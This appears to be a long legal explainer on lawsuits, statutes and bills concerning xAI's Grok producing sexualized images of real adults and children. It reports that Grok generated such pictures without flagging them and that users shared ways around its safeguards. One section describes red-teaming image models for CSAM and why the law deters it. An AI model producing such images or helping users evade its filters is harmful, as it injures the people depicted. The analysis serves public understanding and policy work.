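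The figures are weak evidence of how well xAI prevents abuse. xAI does not break them down, so a report could concern a picture that Grok made, a photograph that someone uploaded or a request that Grok refused. The number of accounts may also exceed the number of people, because one person can open several. If Harwood did so, as xAI alleges, a suspension may delay a determined user only for the time it takes to sign up again. Arrests also do not always lead to convictions, and only 10 cases from X's 2024 reports had ended in convictions when Ars Technica reported the count.

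xAI's total probably leaves out X's reports. It covers more than half a year, yet it is a third of what Oregon's complaint lists for xAI and X Corp. together in January 2026 alone. If X's reports are missing, so is much of what happened on the network where @Grok posted its pictures.

Data on the material the company missed would be more informative than its reports. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the amended Tennessee complaint alleges that Grok made extreme images for Jane Doe 4's stepfather without flagging any harmful behavior. One case can't establish a failure rate, but if the allegation is true, Grok failed to flag thousands of pictures. Federal law also requires companies to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, so a large number of reports is partly evidence of compliance.

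### Criminal cases against users

According to Techdirt, police have arrested a number of people for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after reports from X. Harwood's arrest is the best known, and police also arrested the man accused in Jane Doe 5's case. These cases support xAI's view because they show that existing criminal law can be used against the person who typed the request.

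They also suit prosecutors, because a typed request is unusually direct evidence of what the defendant knew. Making, possessing and distributing CSAM are separate offenses, so a user who saved and traded a single picture may have committed several.

A public request on X is harder to fit into this pattern, because the user may never have held a copy of the picture. The user may still be liable, because federal law punishes anyone who willfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that this law covers causing a company's software to do the act. They could also charge an attempt.

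Most of the January images showed adults, though, so users cannot be charged under CSAM law for them. Prosecutors can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against users who publish some intimate images of adults, but a picture of an adult in a bikini will often fall outside both laws. xAI's warning covered "illegal content", so it did not apply to much of what people complained about.

### The clause that sends suits to Texas

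The terms of service also affect the victims' suits. X's terms include a forum selection clause, which fixes the courts where users and the company must bring their disputes. The clause required suits in California until November 15, 2024, when new terms moved them to Texas, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explains.

A Texas clause was unsurprising because X had just moved its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin, but X chose the federal courts of northern Texas, a district that does not include Bastrop. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this is "a form of judge shopping". Judge O'Connor, who sits in that district, has presided over two other Musk-related suits, and his 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock. X did not answer when KQED asked why it chose those courts.

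Grok's terms are a separate contract. The 2025 version named courts in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, and the April 2026 version added Wichita County. xAI sued Harwood in Wichita Falls, which fits the April 2026 version better than the one in force when police arrested him.

Courts have often enforced X's forum-selection clause. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a California federal judge sent the case to Texas after the plaintiff did not oppose the transfer. The judge followed an earlier ruling in *Doe v. X Corp.*, a case where X had displayed a banner about its new terms for a month.

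St. Clair lost on the same issue in June 2026, when a New York judge enforced the clause against her. She had conceded that she had seen the terms. O'Connor is also assigned xAI's countersuit over St. Clair's choice of New York, which she has called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). The Entertainment Law Review at Loyola Law School suggests that the countersuit may be vexatious litigation, meaning a suit brought mainly to harass. St. Clair's lawyer argued that enforcing the clause would deprive her of her day in court. She can still pursue her case in Texas, but further from home and in courts that xAI chose.

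xAI has done worse with Grok's terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case with no connection to the images, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13 to move the suit to Texas because xAI had hidden the notice too well. On the black sign-up page, xAI had put it at the very bottom in gray type, with links in white. Just above it was a line for people who already had an account, and Freeman reasoned that a new user would stop reading there.

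The chat page had a similar notice that anyone messaging Grok agreed to the terms. xAI told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called that "patently untrue", because the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom. In his blog post *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman calls the design clearly deficient and trivially easy to fix.

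A second California judge agreed in October. Devin Rose had sued over automatic renewals of his SuperGrok subscription, and xAI wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration. Judge Noël Wise refused, again because the sign-up page did not give users adequate notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

Both rulings could matter to Harwood. If he signed up through a similar page and never agreed to the terms, he did not agree to the indemnity either. But a judge in Texas need not follow either decision, and Harwood would have to raise the point himself. The terms do not affect whether he committed a crime.

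In the San José class action, xAI relied on X's clause. It said the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms and had kept using their accounts through June. It also noted that three judges in the same district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and had not shown which screen each plaintiff saw. They said the New Jersey man opened his account in March 2009 under terms that did not bind users to future revisions. They also objected to xAI's reliance on terms revised during the lawsuit.

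On September 28, Judge Pitts refused to transfer or pause the case. Public summaries of the order, such as Law360's, give the outcome but not his reasons. He may have found that the clicks did not amount to consent, and he may also have given weight to the fact that nobody alleges the fourth plaintiff uses X. Whatever his reasons, these plaintiffs can pursue xAI without waiting for the criminal courts to deal with a user.

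### Musk's bikini picture, weak filters and people who never signed up

Critics of xAI mostly accept that users who ask for these pictures are to blame, but they deny that this clears the company. The law generally supports this view, because a user can be guilty of a crime while a company is liable for negligence over the same picture.

Masnick notes that during the surge, Musk had Grok put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and responded "perfect". It is awkward for xAI to condemn users for a kind of picture that Musk had just promoted. xAI can reply that Musk agreed to his own picture, and that a joke about a bikini is not an invitation to undress strangers, let alone children. That is a good answer to an accusation that Musk encouraged CSAM, but a weaker one in a negligence case, where the plaintiffs only need to show that xAI should have expected people to misuse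 the feature and failed to take reasonable care.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, focuses on design, alleging that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product and were slow to act when users openly shared ways around the remaining limits. xAI replies that it tightened its protections promptly once people found ways to misuse Grok. No filter stops everyone, and Harwood may have worked hard to get around this one.

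But xAI's explanation does not fit the flood of images on X, which users could generate with plain requests, or the later Reuters tests. The Harwood suit may help xAI's opponents. To prove that Harwood got around its safeguards, xAI will have to show what they were and how he did it, and lawyers for the victims will want the same records.

A contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it, so the terms do not answer claims by people who never accepted them, such as the girls in the Tennessee case, who had no dealings with xAI. If the person pictured does use X, the choice-of-court clause can determine where she sues, but it does not make the company any less responsible for the picture. Ars Technica reported that victims who ask Grok to remove an image might, by doing so, become bound by Grok's terms, including Musk's choice of court. Freeman's ruling weakens that argument, at least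 for people who used the chat page she examined.

xAI's best reply is that the indemnity puts the final cost on the wrongdoer, where it belongs. That depends on finding the wrongdoer and on his having money. Jane Doe 4's stepfather is dead, so if only users were responsible, she could at most claim against whatever he left behind.

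## The case that existing law covers only part of the harm

A third group thinks users and xAI may both be to blame, but doubts that US law can hold either responsible for much of what happened in January. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant statutes to cover people who make, keep or share illegal images. Those statutes are hard to apply to a company whose model makes pictures on request, and they leave many degrading pictures lawful.

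Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is the best-known proponent of this view. In an interview that Hendrix published as *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (2026), she said that state laws on intimate images mostly target the end user who publishes a picture or threatens to. She sees a clear risk for xAI when the pictures show children, because turning a photo of a real child into CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years and Section 230 is no defense to a federal criminal charge. Pictures of adults are a harder case, and she acknowledged in her January 12 New York Times op-ed, *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, that many of the images may not be illegal.

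Lawyers and congressional staff said much the same in interviews for CyberScoop's *‘Elon Musk is playing with fire’*. Amy Mushahwar, a data privacy lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler, said, "The definitions are not favorable to what we're dealing with right now."

### Bikinis, private pictures and the company behind the model

The most visible gap concerns pictures that stop just short of nudity. The people CyberScoop interviewed thought the TAKE IT DOWN Act clearly covered nudes and sexualized pictures of minors. But Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as an intimate image. Such pictures made up much of what @Grok posted during the flood, so the gap could be very large. CyberScoop suggests that the people pictured could instead use the Act's ban on digital forgeries. That is doubtful, because the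 Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image, so a bikini picture that isn't an intimate image wouldn't be a digital forgery either.

Harassment law may help some victims. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends prosecuting people who use such pictures to intimidate or humiliate someone. But the federal cyberstalking statute requires a course of conduct of at least two acts and an intent to harass or do worse. A stranger who types one request probably doesn't meet that standard. If a hundred strangers each request one bikini picture of the same woman, she can suffer serious harm even though none of them has done enough to be charged. The gap is narrower for children because, as ITIF notes, a picture of a child can be CSAM without nudity.

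Another gap concerns people who make a picture and never publish it. Doing this with CSAM is already a federal crime. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only the distribution of intimate images of adults, not their creation or possession, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of US and English law by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT. So a man who uses Grok's app to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result to himself does not break that Act. This matters for Grok because its most explicit material seems to have come from the private app and website. A 2025 law made creating such images a crime in England and Wales, and some US states also prohibit it, but these laws are hard to enforce because the person pictured may never find out.

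The last gap is the developer's own liability. CyberScoop reports that the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets prosecutors charge people who prompt Grok, but not xAI or Musk. That reading is easier to defend for pictures that users shared themselves than for those @Grok posted under its own name. Mai and colleagues also find that no federal law prohibits making or supplying a tool that produces these images. Texas and Tennessee have such laws for CSAM, but Texas's applies only if the developer's sole intent is to produce it, and Tennessee's covers tools designed for that purpose. Neither fits Grok well, because it makes mostly ordinary pictures. England's new offense also depends on what the maker intended. Minnesota instead prohibits services from letting users nudify identifiable people, whatever the service's main purpose.

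Pfefferkorn also raised the problem of enforcement, which new statutes would not solve. Federal prosecutors have rarely used CSAM law against companies, and she cited reports that the government has moved child exploitation investigators to immigration work. She said platforms now see less follow-up from police on the CSAM they report. Jain doubted that the Trump administration would enforce the law against Musk. Mushahwar expected state attorneys general to act instead, as Virginia and Oregon did in November.

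### Why developers avoid testing for CSAM

Pfefferkorn argues that CSAM law can make AI models less safe. Developers normally look for weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking their own model as a malicious user would. They ask for something forbidden and, if the model complies, fix the weakness.

Testing whether a model will generate CSAM can itself be a crime. If the model complies with the request, the tester may have produced CSAM, and the company now possesses it. The tester can hardly claim this was an accident, because the purpose of the test was to see whether the model would do it. The law has no exception or defense for research or testing, Pfefferkorn told Landers, Cuevas and Craig in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. A narrow federal defense protects someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports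 them, but it does not cover production, and a thorough test could easily yield more than two.

A developer also cannot simply hand the testing to someone else. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), US hotlines such as NCMEC may store CSAM but may not generate it, so they cannot test a model either. The paper adds that only law enforcement may generate it, and police might lack the money or expertise to evaluate AI models.

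The evidence that this deters companies comes mainly from interviews. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police, legislators and victims, for a study announced in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She says they found employees who feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and companies that feared prosecution and bad publicity. Only some of the 52 worked for platforms, so the study shows that this fear exists but not how common it is. At least one company tests anyway. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not say how they stay within the law.

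Other developers use substitutes. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, advises them to assume that a model can make CSAM if it can depict both children and nude adults. A developer can check for each of these separately without breaking the law. It could then try to remove one of them from the training data, but two experiments suggest that this may not be enough:

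- Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate photographs of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blondes in glasses, although no training photo had combined the two.
- A team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University filtered out about 94 percent of the training images of children. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

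Glasses are a much simpler addition than nudity, so these results may not carry over fully. A direct test would settle the question for any particular model, but developers are afraid to run one.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a safe harbor, a rule protecting companies from prosecution for responsible testing. She would limit it to a company's own employees and contractors to stop abusers from posing as testers. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith cybersecurity research, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it. She told Mithani that some people in Congress resist the idea because they want to punish large technology companies rather than help them.

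The United States still had no federal exemption for model testing in November 2026, according to Mai and colleagues. They list no state exemptions either, though Mithani reports that Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. A state exception offers little protection while federal law still applies. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorize organizations to test models, but the scheme is not yet running. The closest bill in Congress may be the Safe Cloud Storage Act, summarized by BillTrack50, which went to the House in May 2026. It would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for police, but it would not cover model testing.

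CSAM law does limit how xAI can test Grok, but those limits explain little of what Grok did in January, because no CSAM law prevented xAI from asking Grok to put a consenting adult employee in a bikini. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but expresses doubt that xAI wants a much safer model, given that the company sells Grok as unfiltered. The limits on testing better explain failures involving explicit images of children, such as those Jane Doe 4 alleges. Even for those failures, if xAI had chosen to block all edits to photos of children, it could have lawfully tested the block by requesting harmless edits.

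### What the DEFIANCE Act would change

The main bill aimed at these gaps is the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits). It would expand a 2022 law that lets people sue in federal court when someone discloses real intimate images of them. The Senate passed it unanimously on January 13, 2026, amid the outcry over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

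Under the text of U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the person pictured could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without consent:

- produced a forgery, or possessed one, with intent to disclose it;
- disclosed a forgery;
- solicited and received a forgery;
- produced a forgery, even with no plan to share it, if the person pictured was harmed or was reasonably likely to be.

The defendant must also have known that there was no consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. For a claim about production alone, the defendant must also have known of the harm or recklessly ignored the possibility of it.

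The phrase "solicited and received" fits Grok's users unusually well, because a user who asked @Grok for a nude picture of someone could be liable without having made, uploaded or saved it. The claim for production alone would cover pictures that people make and keep to themselves.

A plaintiff could recover a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead seek her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the conduct. She would only have to show gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove which expenses and other income to subtract. This could help in a suit against xAI, because outsiders don't know how much it earns from these pictures. A court could also award punitive damages, order the defendant to delete the images and let the plaintiff use a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering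 the violation or turning 18, whichever came later.

Whether she could sue xAI is uncertain. The bill allows suits against "any person", a term that in federal statutes normally includes companies, so xAI could be a defendant if it counts as the producer of Grok's pictures. But the plaintiff would have to show that xAI *knowingly* produced the forgery, the same obstacle that the Tennessee plaintiffs face under Masha's Law. Showing that xAI was reckless about consent would not meet that requirement. The bill does not mention AI developers or Section 230, and it expressly does not limit other federal law, so xAI could still raise Section 230 as a defense.

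Nothing in the bill's text makes hosting such material a violation by itself, but the text does not limit suits to individuals. Leonard (2026), in *Unmoderated and Unhinged*, goes too far in writing that the bill would make platforms liable for hosting. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* is closer on hosting, but incorrectly says the bill would create liability only for individuals.

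The bill would not help everyone Grok harmed. It covers only intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones, which would exclude most bikini pictures. It also has no provision applying it to past conduct, and courts usually presume that new liability is not retroactive. The people whose pictures Grok altered in January would therefore probably have to rely on other laws.

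The House has not voted on it. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Republican, lead a companion bill that had nearly 60 co-sponsors by July. Four people working on the legislation told Politico that Republican leaders were blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). The sources are anonymous and want the bill to pass, which is reason for some caution about their account of the leaders' motives. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but gave no timeline.

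Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a House vote on the DEFIANCE Act, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported. In early December the Senate's version was still at the House desk, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), so House leaders could bring it to a vote without waiting for a committee. If the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

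### Other bills in Congress

Several other pending bills would cover parts of the problem that DEFIANCE leaves out:

- **H.R. 2564**, from Representative Nancy Mace, would prohibit producing or distributing intimate forgeries of identifiable people. It had only been introduced when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed it in March 2026, as had **H.R. 1283**, a ban on child pornography made with AI.
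- **The NO FAKES Act** would give people a federal right over their voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The right does not depend on nudity, so this bill might cover bikini pictures. The committee approved it in June.
- **The AI LEAD Act**, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the most direct attempt to hold developers liable for harmful design. It is before the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right*, which supports it.

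### Is a new law needed?

Some lawyers think current law covers xAI because Grok generates the pictures, so the company cannot treat them as someone else's content. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a law school class on AI in litigation, said in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* that Section 230 will not protect such systems. ITIF, which opposes sweeping new rules for AI, also thinks a service should be responsible for the legality of pictures that its chatbot makes and posts publicly.

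This answers only part of Pfefferkorn's case. Without Section 230 protection, xAI could be sued, but the plaintiff would still need to identify a law that xAI had broken. Several laws could apply to explicit pictures of real children. For a bikini picture of an adult, the plaintiff may have only general claims like those in the San José case. It is also unclear whether ITIF's principle would apply to pictures that users make privately with Grok and then decide whether to share.

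The other objection is that broader laws would restrict lawful speech. ITIF argues that a free society has to allow some offensive expression, and that vague rules invite censorship. A ban on all unauthorized bikini pictures could cover a joke about a politician. Supporters of DEFIANCE avoid much of this problem by keeping the bill narrow, and the digital rights group Fight for the Future argues in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill's specificity protects online speech. But the bill therefore leaves out most of the pictures @Grok posted in January.

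Pfefferkorn shares some of the concern about speech. She fears that people will use the TAKE IT DOWN Act to remove material that is not intimate, and notes that President Trump said he would use it against unfavorable material about himself. She wants platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they refuse and why.

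## Which images of minors are illegal under federal law

Nudity alone does not decide whether a picture of a minor is illegal under federal law. What matters is whether the picture shows "sexually explicit conduct" and how it is connected to a real child. Section 2256 of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, defines child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM, as a visual depiction of such conduct that meets at least one of three conditions:

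- **Paragraph (A):** its production involved the use of a real minor engaging in that conduct.
- **Paragraph (B):** it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in that conduct.
- **Paragraph (C):** someone created, adapted or modified it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in that conduct.

Under federal law, anyone under 18 is a minor, whatever the age of consent in their state. Since 2008, the definition of "visual depiction" has also covered transmitted image data, even if it isn't stored permanently. A picture that Grok delivers to a user can therefore qualify even if the user never saves it.

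Paragraph (A) describes photographs and films of real abuse. Few of Grok's pictures should fit it, because a girl posing for a yearbook portrait is not engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if Grok later makes the portrait sexual. It could apply if a user uploaded an existing abuse image and had Grok alter it. A more ambitious argument is that, if xAI trained Grok on CSAM as alleged, every later picture "uses" the children in the training data. That would stretch the meaning of "using" a long way, since nobody could identify which child a given picture had used.

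An image can fall under paragraph (B) even if it shows no real child. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor, so drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count. Paragraph (B) also has its own, narrower list of sexual conduct, and much of that list applies only if the viewer can see part of someone's genitals or pubic area.

Paragraph (C), which Congress wrote for morphed images, fits Grok's pictures best. The minor must be recognizable as an actual person from the face, likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark, but prosecutors do not have to prove who the person is. The person must also have been under 18 when someone altered the picture, or the picture must use an image of that person as a minor. A picture made from a childhood photo of Ashley St. Clair can therefore count. If a user had instead asked Grok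 to make a photo of her as an adult look younger, paragraph (C) would not apply.

### What "sexually explicit" covers

For paragraphs (A) and (C), sexually explicit conduct means actual or simulated intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or a lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals or pubic area "of any person". Because of the words "of any person", a morphed image can meet the definition even if the body in it belongs to an adult or to nobody.

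The list does not include breasts, so a picture of a topless 16-year-old that shows nothing the statute names is not CSAM under these paragraphs, although many people would assume it is.

Most of the difficult cases concern lascivious exhibition, which the statute does not define. Many courts use six factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal judge in California. Selig (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, lists them in a request for Supreme Court review on behalf of a convicted man, William Dahl:

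- whether the child's genital or pubic area is the focal point;
- whether the setting is sexually suggestive;
- whether the pose is unnatural or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age;
- whether the child is clothed, partly clothed or nude;
- whether the picture suggests coyness or willingness to engage in sexual activity;
- whether the maker intended or designed it to elicit a sexual response.

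The list is a guide, so a picture can qualify without meeting every factor. The federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind the trial courts in their regions, disagree about whether juries should use it at all. By Selig's count, nine use at least some of the factors. The appeals court for the District of Columbia rejects them as a definition, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, discourages their routine use. Selig was arguing for one side, but the government has conceded that the courts disagree, though it calls the conflict narrow.

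Courts disagree most sharply over how much the maker's intent matters. The Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, kept the factors by a single vote in 2024 and repeated that a picture of a child acting innocently can be lascivious if its maker meant it to be sexual. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Hillie* (2022) that the conduct shown must itself be sexual, whatever the maker intended. Several other courts consider intent only to help judge what the image shows.

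Whether a court considers intent could decide some cases about Grok. Courts often have to guess what a photographer intended, but a Grok user has typed out a request. In a court that gives weight to intent, that request could help show that a borderline picture is CSAM. In Washington, D.C., the request could not make a picture CSAM if the picture was not sexual on its face.

Most of the suits against xAI are in California, where earlier Ninth Circuit decisions based on *Dost* still bind trial judges. The defendant in *United States v. Hutton* (Nelson and Graber, 2025) conceded this point, although Graber wrote separately that the circuit's case law had moved far from the statute's text. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, also uses the *Dost* factors, so a court would probably apply a similar test in St. Clair's case.

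### Swimwear and transparent clothing

Federal law can treat a picture of a child as CSAM even if the child is clothed. The leading decision is *United States v. Knox*, written by Judge Cowen for the Third Circuit in 1994. Stephen Knox had bought videos of girls in opaque bathing suits, leotards or underwear, with the camera focused on their genital areas, according to Deseret News' *Court reaffirms clothed porn conviction*. The court rejected the Clinton administration's narrower reading of the law and upheld his conviction.

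Congress took the same position that year, stating in a note reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography* that an exhibition need not involve nudity, or even clothing through which the outline of the body is visible. Courts still apply the rule. Under the draft jury instructions at a trial reviewed in *United States v. Shannon Donoho* (2023), an exhibition could include areas covered by clothing.

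Not every picture of a child in a bikini is illegal. *Knox* defined a lascivious exhibition as one that draws attention to the genital or pubic area to excite the viewer sexually, and the Third Circuit repeated that definition in *United States v. Allan Clark*. The girls in Knox's videos wore ordinary clothes, and the court's decision depended on how they were filmed.

### What the Supreme Court allows Congress to ban

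The First Amendment normally protects sexual images, so the government can ban them only for a reason that courts accept. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces a recent appeals court opinion that reviews the main Supreme Court cases.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold films of young boys to an undercover officer. It held that the Constitution does not protect sexually explicit pictures of real children, even when they are not legally obscene. Its reasons were mostly about harm to the children pictured. Making the pictures abuses the child, each copy is a lasting record of the abuse, and sales fund more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possessing such pictures at home, so that they could reduce demand.

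In 1996, Congress went further and banned any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if no child was involved in making it. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that the reasoning of *Ferber* did not apply to virtual pictures because nobody had abused a child to make them. The Court also struck down a ban on material promoted in a way that gave the impression it showed minors.

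After the decision, the government could still prosecute virtual pictures that were obscene. The Court did not rule on paragraph (C), the ban on morphed images, because the industry group had not challenged it. But the Court observed that morphed images affect the interests of real children and are "closer" to the pictures in *Ferber*.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) described as restoring the government's ability to prosecute these offenses. The act gave paragraph (B) its present wording, replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". A defendant charged with distributing, receiving or possessing child pornography under section 2252A can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the picture. This defense does not apply to morphed images under paragraph (C).

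The Supreme Court has not decided whether the new paragraph (B) is constitutional. The new wording is narrower, but it still covers photorealistic pictures of invented children, and the Court's main objection in 2002 was that the old wording banned pictures made without harming any child.

### Obscene pictures of children who may not exist

The 2003 law also created section 1466A, which avoids that objection by relying on obscenity. The section, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The minor does not have to exist, and drawings and cartoons count. Producing, distributing or receiving such a picture carries five to twenty years in prison for a first offense, the same penalty as for distributing or receiving child pornography.

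Courts decide what is obscene with a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct, as the law defines it, in a patently offensive way;
- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

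A jury might well find that a photorealistic picture of a child in a sex act is obscene. The verdict would be harder to predict for a nude picture without an obvious sexual act, especially because community standards vary.

Section 1466A also creates an alternative offense for pictures of intercourse, bestiality or sadistic abuse that appear to involve a minor. For these, prosecutors need to prove only one part of the *Miller* obscenity test, that the picture lacks serious value. Omitting the rest of the test makes this offense more open to constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court faulted the 1996 law for not incorporating the test.

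The version that requires full obscenity is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a man's argument that he could not be guilty of receiving obscene anime images because they showed no real children. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the child depicted is real or fictional.

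### The disagreement over morphed images

The Supreme Court did not rule on morphed images in 2002, so lower courts have had to decide whether such images are more like photographs of abuse or invented pictures.

Most have chosen the first. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put girls' faces on the bodies of naked adults. He got one girl's picture while repairing her parents' computer, and he labeled the images with the girls' real first names, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Hotaling*. He had not distributed the images, though he had prepared them for a website. The court found that they could still damage the girls' reputations and emotional well-being.

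The Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil case closer to the suits against xAI. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, had altered stock photographs of two girls to show courts how easily someone could fake child pornography. The girls' families sued him under the same damages law that the Tennessee teenagers are using against xAI. Each girl won $150,000, even though Boland's purpose was not sexual and the pictures were courtroom exhibits.

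The Eighth Circuit took a different view in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), in which a man had put a girl's face over that of an adult woman in a picture of her having sex. The court relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on videos of animal cruelty and described child pornography as a special case because its market was closely tied to the abuse of children. The Eighth Circuit concluded from this that a morphed picture loses all First Amendment protection only if it shows the abuse of a real minor. The picture in its earlier case *United States v. Bach* (2005) met that condition because the body was also a child's. New Hampshire's highest court had also found that the First Amendment protected morphed images that combined a child's face with an adult's body.

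Costa (2020) gives the fullest answer to *Anderson* in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr*, a Fifth Circuit case. Mecham had put his four granddaughters' faces into pornography involving adults. A computer technician found the files, and police eventually recovered more than 30,000 of them. Mecham argued that the pictures were protected speech because nobody had abused the girls to make them.

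Costa replied that courts have long upheld convictions for real photographs that record no abuse, including pictures taken with a hidden bathroom camera and cropped to focus on a child's genitals. If *Stevens*, a case about animals, had limited the law to records of abuse, a single paragraph would have undone much of ordinary child pornography law. Costa's seems the better argument, because the girl in a morphed picture has to live with it whether or not the body is hers.

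In practice, the courts' disagreement matters most when someone keeps such a picture without sharing it. The court in *Anderson* still upheld the conviction, because a ban on *distributing* the picture was a sufficiently narrow way to protect the child. *Mecham* was a possession case, but it did not completely settle whether someone can be punished for keeping a picture privately, because the defendant had not claimed a right to privacy in his own home.

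In all of these cases someone pasted a child's face onto an existing body, whereas Grok generates the body. That difference should not help a defendant under paragraph (C), which covers pictures someone has "created" as well as those they have modified. Under *Anderson*, a court would probably treat a generated body the same way as an adult's, since neither shows the abuse of a real minor.

*Mecham* binds federal trial courts in Texas. The Ninth Circuit had not directly decided the point when Costa surveyed the cases, so a judge in San José may have more freedom, though most precedent favors the plaintiffs.

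### The Anderegg case

The main test of how these rules apply to AI is the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Police traced the sender's account to Anderegg and searched his home. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion to make extremely realistic images of young children in sexual acts (Lee, 2026). The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many showing child sexual abuse.

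When the Justice Department announced the charges, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM." Prosecutors nevertheless based the case on section 1466A, the obscenity law, and later conceded that the charged pictures did not show any actual child. They accused the defendant of producing and distributing obscene images, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one.

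In February 2025, Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state can punish the sale of obscenity but not its mere possession at home. Newser's *Appeal Asks* (2025) reported the following month that prosecutors had appealed.

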